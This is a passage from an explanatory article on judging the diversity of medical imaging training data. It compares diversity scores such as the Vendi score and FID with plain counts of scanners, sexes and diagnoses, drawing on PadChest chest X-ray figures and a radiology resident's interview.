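The results by sex are also hard to interpret. The model trained on men had the highest AUC for both men (0.817) and women (0.812), but its training set had 196 positive images, compared with 110 in the women's set. Larrazabal and colleagues used the same number of cases for each sex.

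### A radiologist's view of diversity

Sourget and colleagues also interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity in chest radiographs. Manufacturers process the raw signal differently, which changes the texture of the image. PadChest records only the manufacturer, but two devices from the same manufacturer can process the signal differently.

The resident mentioned patient demographics only when asked, explaining that trainees learn how common a disease is in men and women, not that it looks different in them. Severity also seemed unimportant for chest radiographs, which are too imprecise to show small differences, though it would matter more on CT. The resident wanted tests on patients with several diseases at once, which the large subgroup tests of finished models left out.

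These are one trainee's opinions about one kind of scan, and a liver radiologist might well have started with contrast phase. The interview is still a useful check on the scores, because FID also showed a bigger difference between scanners than between sexes.

### When a score is useful

A diversity score can help when there are no records to count. A developer could use a Vendi score to help detect that 100,000 CT slices are mostly near-copies from a few patients, or to help choose which of several unlabelled collections to pay radiologists to label. If a model's developer shared the features of its training images, a hospital could calculate the FID between those images and its own scans, and test the model more carefully if the distance was large. Comparisons like these make sense only if they use the same similarity measure or network throughout.

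A score can't replace a table of counts, because very different datasets can have the same score. In the four-image example, two pairs of matching images score 2 whether the pairs differ by sex, scanner or contrast phase. A hospital that scans mostly children can't tell from a score of 2 whether the dataset includes any children.

The Vendi score and FID also do not use the diagnosis. If someone shuffled the diagnoses among the PadChest images, both scores would stay the same, but the link between scanner and collapsed lung would disappear. A table of scanner by diagnosis shows that link. Collapsed lung is marked as present in 270 of 43,047 Philips images and 36 of 43,413 Imaging Dynamics images.
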